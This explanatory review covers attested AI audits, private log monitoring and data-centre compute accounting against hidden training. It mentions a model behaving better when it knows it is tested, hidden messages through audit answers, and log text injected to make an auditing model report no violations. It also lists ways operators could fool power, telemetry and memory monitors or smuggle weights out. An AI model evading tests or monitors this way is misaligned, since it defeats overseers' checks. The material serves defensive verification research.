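A regulator may need only one fact, such as which dataset a company used to fine-tune a model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, designed a system that certifies such claims, which they call properties. Each property relates an operation to its inputs and output. For a benchmark, it is:

score = Evaluate(model, test data)

The enclave runs the test, hashes the model, the test data and the score, and puts the hashes in a quote with evidence about the GPU. The verifier compares them with reference values from a trusted authority, which might publish the hash of an approved test. The system can also certify data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantisation and individual chats.

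Large training datasets are hard to certify because they often don't fit in protected memory. The enclave reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could change a record between an initial check and its use. Hashing each record as the enclave reads it solves that problem, but the chained hash used for boot measurements would give a different result for every order.

PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose three records have the values 7, 12 and 30, and the prime is 101:

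7 × 12 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96

The remainder is 96 regardless of the order of the records. If the host changes the last record so that its value becomes 31, the remainder becomes 79. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, which reveals whether the host has swapped records.

The researchers tested PAL\*M on Intel TDX with an H100. Their baseline was the same confidential machine without PAL\*M, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself. The paper reports overhead below 11% for common operations, but that figure is the extra time as a share of the new total, which makes the increase look smaller. The table shows the extra time as a share of the original time. The dataset stayed on disk in the first two rows and the last one.

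| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
| Llama chat, 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
| Llama, single-prompt proof | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Preparing 1% of a book dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

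The single-prompt proof takes so long mainly because the enclave spends 27 seconds hashing files such as the model. In the chat, it hashes them once for all 50 prompts. Data preparation is slow because hashing a record takes almost as long as processing it. Keeping the dataset in protected memory reduced the increase in running time to under 1%. The company can also reuse the certificate each time it uses the prepared data.

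*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) extends certificates to facts that exist only while a computation runs, such as its location and energy use. Nobody can measure these afterwards, even with access to the finished model. A certificate of location is only as reliable as the separate method used to determine the location. Akkus and Rimac describe their methods as proofs of concept.

### An agreed question and a yes-or-no answer

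An auditor may also want to check a company's records, for example to find out each week whether the gateway answered any request that its rules forbid. The logs contain this information, but they also contain users' private conversations.

Auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype from 2026, uses a language model to read such records. The company and the auditor first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted output. Each step is either ordinary code or a prompt for a named open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Both parties sign the plan, check the enclave's quote and encrypt their inputs for the enclave.

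For the gateway, the company would supply the week's logs, and the model would check whether each conversation broke a rule. A few lines of code would then reduce the results to a single yes or no for the auditor. The prototype can run example plans in a real confidential virtual machine, but its developers were still looking for people to apply it to an actual problem.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the enclave gives n answers, each with k possible values, the maximum leakage is:

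n × log₂(k) bits

One yes-or-no answer a week can reveal at most 52 × log₂(2) = 52 bits a year. That is enough for a random eight-character password of letters and digits, which contains about 48 bits. A 128-bit encryption key would take almost two and a half years. The limit holds even if the model malfunctions or follows a hidden instruction, because ordinary code controls what leaves the enclave.

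The parties must count everything the auditor can observe. If a run can also fail visibly, it has three outcomes, and the yearly limit rises to 52 × log₂(3), or about 82 bits. The timing of an answer can carry information too, so the enclave should release each answer at a fixed hour. Extra runs also increase the limit. The limit doesn't measure how sensitive each bit is, and a single yes might reveal an important commercial secret.

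Written answers are much harder to control. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that a model in a TEE can still reveal private inputs in what it writes. They train the model to resist requests to repeat sensitive details, and use a monitor to detect and paraphrase answers that reveal them. In their tests, leakage was negligible and performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. That result depends on which attacks they tried, whereas the one-bit limit applies to any attack on the model.

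### Appeals and misleading inputs

The model will sometimes flag a harmless conversation. In the prototype's design, the company then has a fixed time to appeal by supplying more context or proposing another question that would settle the matter. The enclave evaluates the appeal using prompts that both parties have signed, so the auditor does not see the underlying data. The design assumes that a wrongly accused company can always produce evidence that clears it. This seems optimistic, because some accusations require the company to prove that something never happened.

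A dishonest company could also keep changing its appeal until the model accepts it. The proposal therefore includes a public ledger of successful and failed appeals, which would expose repeated attempts. For each successful appeal, the model would add a few words of explanation. But five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 50 bits, so one explanation could leak almost as much as a year of weekly answers. It would be safer to have the model choose from a short list of standard reasons.

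The company could also put text in its logs that tricks the model into reporting no violations. As with a public guardrail, it can download the model and test the text privately until the trick works. The auditor can add a detector for such text and let the company appeal if the detector is wrong. Proven attempts could lead to legal action, but this doesn't help if nobody detects them.

Keeping the model's weights secret would stop the company from practising against it in private, but the company would have to trust a model it cannot inspect. The model's yes-or-no answers could carry a hidden message to the auditor. One compromise is to use five secret models from different organisations and release only the majority answer, so that at least three would have to cooperate to send such a message.

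### Safety monitoring of encrypted logs

The same method could limit what an AI company learns when it monitors customers for misuse. Some customers require zero data retention, which means the company deletes their conversations. This protects privacy but prevents the company from noticing a dangerous project split into many harmless-looking requests.

In the proposed alternative, the company encrypts the conversations so that only the enclave can decrypt them. When the company requests a search, the enclave checks it against a published monitoring policy. It might allow a search for users seeking help with biological weapons but refuse one for customers' political views. If the search is allowed, a model reads the conversations, and further checks remove personal data and block results that concern too few people.

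This arrangement is less private than deletion because the conversations still exist. An attack that extracts the enclave's key would expose the whole archive, and a company that hosts its own servers has both the encrypted files and physical access to the machine. The company may also have read the conversations as they took place. To prevent that, the gateway and the model must also run in TEEs.

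### What a valid audit result leaves open

A signed score shows that a particular model got that score on a particular test, but the test may be too small to detect rare failures, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The same weights can also behave differently with a new system prompt or looser sampling settings, so the serving enclave's measurement has to cover these as well.

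Selective publication is another problem. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. Enclaves would have certified all 27 scores accurately. If the auditor recorded the start of every test in the transparency log, missing results would be visible.

The hash of an input likewise does not show that the input was complete. If the company removes the worst conversations before supplying its logs, the model can read the rest correctly and still give a misleading answer. Numbering the entries with a trusted counter, as Omega does, would reveal these gaps, but it would not reveal requests that bypassed the gateway, because the gateway never logged them.

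For this reason, auditor-in-a-box also relies on human inspectors. An evaluator with access to the company's systems would choose the questions, connect the enclave to the right records, and return regularly to check that the connection still works. The company could still run an unaudited copy of the model elsewhere (attack C), and finding such undeclared computation requires evidence from outside the enclave.

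An operator who used a hardware attack to steal an attestation key could sign a perfect result for a test that never ran. The dates of log entries would help an auditor decide which tests to repeat, but only if somebody discovered the theft.

### Legal demand for audits

Legal requirements for audits and documentation are a major reason for this research. Schnabl and colleagues cite several regulations and policy initiatives that call for audits of AI systems. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, training procedures and the origin of data. Akkus and Rimac also cite legal restrictions on where companies process data, so they want certificates to record location.

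A law can require a company to demonstrate these things without specifying a technology. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future legislation might explicitly endorse methods like theirs, which implies they did not think existing law did. They also argue that these methods could move the cost of audits from regulators to AI companies. That would help regulators with small budgets, but they would still need the expertise to choose the tests and review the enclave's code.

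Official guidance may come before legislation. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both AI developers' systems and other organisations' data. NIST plans to use the results in voluntary standards and recommendations.

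## From one attested machine to a whole data centre

An enclave can certify a score or an answer only if the work runs inside it. A regulator, or a state that has agreed with others to limit AI training, also needs to know about work that a company would rather hide. This is attack C on a larger scale, because the operator might secretly train a new model instead of running an unfiltered copy of an existing one.

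### Three requirements for a declaration

One common proposal is for AI companies to declare their workloads, much as states declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Suppose a company declares that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs does nothing but answer users' questions with approved models. For each piece of work, it logs the time, the server and the model, with hashes of the input and output. Gloria Z, whose post does not necessarily reflect the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets three requirements for such declarations:

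- **Accuracy.** The work happened as described. A company could otherwise overstate how much computing a harmless job needed and use the difference for something else.
- **Adherence to policy.** The work used an approved model and the required safeguards.
- **Completeness.** The declarations account for almost all the available computing power, with no undeclared chips and no hidden work on declared ones.

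Attestation helps with accuracy and adherence. If the gateway's measured code writes the log, a valid attestation quote is evidence that the entries describe real requests and that the filters ran.

Attestation does much less for completeness, because a quote describes one virtual machine and, as in attack C, the operator can start another beside it. Requiring a quote from every server would help, but a quote does not show how long a machine kept running. An operator could presumably attest in the morning, shut the machine down, train a hidden model on the same GPUs, and restart the approved image before the next check.

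### What one per cent can train

Gloria Z estimates how much an operator could do with a small hidden share. Suppose each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10^15 operations a second and the operator hides 1% of the total:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The figure of 10^24 operations is the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty. The calculation assumes that the hidden GPUs always run at full speed, but real training is slower because GPUs wait for data and for each other. The table therefore also shows results at 40% of full speed, an illustrative value, and includes the threshold of 10^26 operations from a US executive order on AI that was in force until January 2025.

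| Hidden share | Speed achieved | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 116 days | 32 years |
| 1% | 40% | 289 days | 79 years |
| 5% | 40% | 58 days | 16 years |
| 10% | 40% | 29 days | 8 years |

The precision an auditor needs therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A hidden 1% of this data centre is too small to break a limit of 10^26, but it can break a limit of 10^24 within a year even at the lower speed.

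*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes an approach called compute accounting. The company keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the company then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 GPU-hours at full speed. Since 10,000 GPUs provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.3% of them to rule out one such run.

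### Ways to find the missing hours

Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence to supplement attestation.

| Evidence | What it could detect | Privacy cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the GPU | Training on a GPU declared as serving users | Low for coarse readings; detailed counters can leak secrets | Servers with up to eight GPUs |
| Power measurement | Activity or energy use that does not fit the declared work | Detailed physical readings can reveal a model's structure | One GPU at a time |
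| Network measurement | Data leaving the centre that no declared work explains | The verifier holds hashes, but the company must store the traffic | A design, with a partial software simulation |
| Memory challenges | Another model taking up GPU memory | Low: the verifier sees response times and hashes | GPUs of two NVIDIA generations |
| Recomputation of random samples | False declarations | Someone must rerun private data on a private model | Small models in CPU enclaves |

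None of these tests comes close to the scale of a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and describes those in policy proposals as "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They also disguised training in 20 ways, such as mixing it with inference or padding it with idle time. Detection stayed above 90% for most disguises that were not in the classifier's training data, but fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest.

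False alarms become a problem in a large data centre. The classifier labelled 3.06% of other work as training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the 10,000 GPUs, three times as many as the 100 in the hidden 1%. Longer monitoring would help only if the false alarms did not keep recurring on the same workloads.

The operator must also be unable to falsify the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed record of its use. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent such tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such hardware could also report how much computing a workload used without exposing its contents. More detailed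 counters would make the accounts more precise, but Gloria Z points to attacks that used processor counters to extract secrets from AMD's confidential virtual machines.

**Power.** A sensor on the power cable does not depend on the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of declared work (inference and idling). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

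The detector's weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own hardware. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on declared work and still caught undisguised training, so neither check exposed the fault.

**Memory challenges.** Monfared and colleagues store random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable times, ask for a hash that requires reading it in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for another model, the answer arrives late:

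extra delay ≈ amount of data / speed of the connection to the GPU

For example, sending 10 gigabytes over a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection would add 0.2 seconds. The researchers present their measurements as indicators of use, not as proof. Their method can distinguish between GPU models but not between GPUs of the same model. In a data centre full of identical GPUs, an operator could perhaps reserve a few to answer challenges for the rest. The random data also takes up memory that legitimate work might need.

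### How much a power meter can rule out

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much hidden computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the maximum amount of hidden work that a perfect power meter could not rule out, as a share of what the GPU could do in the declared number format.

The difficulty is that operations differ in how much energy they use. On an NVIDIA A100, declared 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending mainly on the numbers involved. The cheapest hidden 8-bit operations used about 0.51. A company can therefore run its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. If the declared work takes up a share h of the GPU's capacity, the hidden work must stay within two limits:

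energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the GPU's idle power. The factor of 2 is there because the GPU can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Declaring more work gives the company more energy use in which to conceal hidden work, but leaves less of the GPU free to do it. Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's capacity in the declared format.

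It may be impossible for a real schedule to reach that bound, but the researchers built one that hid 41%. They then calculated how far extra knowledge would lower the bound.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded |
|---|---|
| The declared number format | 116% |
| The energy used by the declared work, from rerunning it under the same conditions | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured examples of language-model computation | 7.1% |
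| The GPU never returns to a cold, idle state | 5.9% |

Each row also relies on the assumptions in the rows above it. The second row already requires knowing the GPU's clock speed, and an outsider has no way to learn this with any method that is ready for use. Without that knowledge, the bound stays near 100%.

Kimpson and colleagues give no result for a whole facility, where an operator could spread work over many machines. If the most favourable figure applied to the 10,000 GPUs, the hidden 5.9% would reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days. Power measurement alone is therefore too imprecise for compute accounting at that threshold.

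### Checking what leaves the building

A hidden model is of limited use if nothing can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all traffic in and out. The company keeps the data, and the verifier keeps the hashes and later picks some at random. The company must then show, in a facility that protects its secrets, that declared work produced the matching data.

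The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as for compromised chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that this favours the verifier, since a dishonest operator has to escape detection every time. It also notes that a mismatch might come from a random hardware error, which gives a dishonest operator an excuse.

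These odds apply to records of traffic, not to computing time. A training run that sends nothing out creates no false record. The company could also smuggle a finished model out inside ordinary answers, because repeated runs of a language model can differ slightly and a check must tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data in each token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be:

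200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

That is enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days, but only if the whole data centre ran at full capacity and the company controlled every answer. Making inference exactly repeatable would reduce the leak.

Rerunning the work also requires a place that both sides trust. Gloria Z suggests a second confidential virtual machine, as in enclave audits, but it would be exposed to the same attacks on TEEs. Scher and Thiergart call a trusted facility of this kind "a tall order".

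Measurements inside a declared data centre cannot reveal undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for these through inspections, suppliers' records of specialised equipment, and satellite images, including infrared. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to find hidden rooms. Tracking chips from factory to owner could work even if a state split its hidden computing among many small sites, which are harder to see from above.

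### What a chip vendor could forge

Attestation also depends on the chip's manufacturer, which certifies each chip's key. AMD, Intel or NVIDIA could therefore forge evidence without breaking any hardware. A manufacturer could keep a copy of a chip's private key when making the chip, or certify a new key that belongs to no chip. It could then use either key to sign a report containing any measurement. A manufacturer could also sign firmware that contains a backdoor.

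A state with power over the vendor could demand the same things. All three companies have their headquarters in the United States. If the US used their chips to prove to China that it was keeping an agreement, it could in principle order the vendors to forge quotes for data centres that were breaking the agreement. It could also use a forged quote to get a foreign company's key broker to release a model's weights. Gloria Z cites no case of a vendor doing this, but thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on vendors from one country.

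Open chip designs would make some backdoors easier to find. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks firmware and protects keys. Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. But the rest of a server processor, including its memory encryption, can remain closed even if its root of trust is open.

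Outsiders would also have to check that the factory followed the published design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter a few transistors or replace the chip inside its package, and no software update could repair the chip. If designs stay closed, a law could require vendors to show them to outside experts in confidence. This would help with design flaws but not with tampering at the factory.

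Requiring certificates from several parties would stop one vendor from forging a chip's identity alone. The certificates would have to come from institutions in rival states, whose inspectors could watch each chip generate its key. Attestation quotes from both an AMD and an Intel chip would not be enough, because one government has power over both companies.

Gloria Z sees another possible solution in physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny, random differences between chips. The vendor doesn't have to choose the key or load it onto the chip, so keeping a copy is harder. But somebody must still certify that the key came from a genuine chip, and a dishonest vendor could certify a key it generated on an ordinary computer. The method would work best combined with certification by rivals.

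Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each side its own processors at the data centre's boundary. Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side watch the other's output without changing it. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but both must be sure that the building has no other communication channels.

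### Who would pay for auditable infrastructure, and whom it would serve

Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will pay for much of this work. Companies that sell private AI services already need attested servers, auditable code and public release logs, and auditors could build on them. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) also wants to build on existing attestation, extending it to whole data centres by linking it with tamper-evident cameras and access records that third parties can check.

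Customers who want privacy seem likely to pay for only part of what it takes to attest a whole data centre. They want to know that the server handling their prompt keeps it secret, but they have little reason to pay for evidence about every other GPU in the building. Gloria Z concedes that companies would also gain little from protecting their systems against hostile states.

Some critics object to using TEEs for AI governance at all. Companies have used TEEs to enforce copy protection, and have locked start-up software to protect their business models, against the wishes of the devices' owners. The critics expect AI chips to be used in the same way. They are most concerned about proposals to build GPUs that run only centrally approved software. Such GPUs would make much of the accounting unnecessary, but would give whoever approves the software power over what everyone else may compute.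 Attestation alone only reports what software a machine started, but a government could still require every data centre to report and then add surveillance to the approved software.

Gloria Z shares the fear of mass surveillance and proposes auditing how software handles data, so that nobody has to read the data. Public code would let outsiders notice if a government added surveillance, but would not stop the government from adding it.

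Other critics doubt that watching large data centres would achieve much. They expect decisive advances to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their methods, after which tens of thousands of groups might be able to build a dangerous system. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by contrast, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. The disagreement is largely about whether dangerous systems will continue to need very large amounts of computing. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that better algorithms and training spread over many sites would make verification harder. If better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a given model from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, the hidden 1% could train it in 12 days instead of 116.
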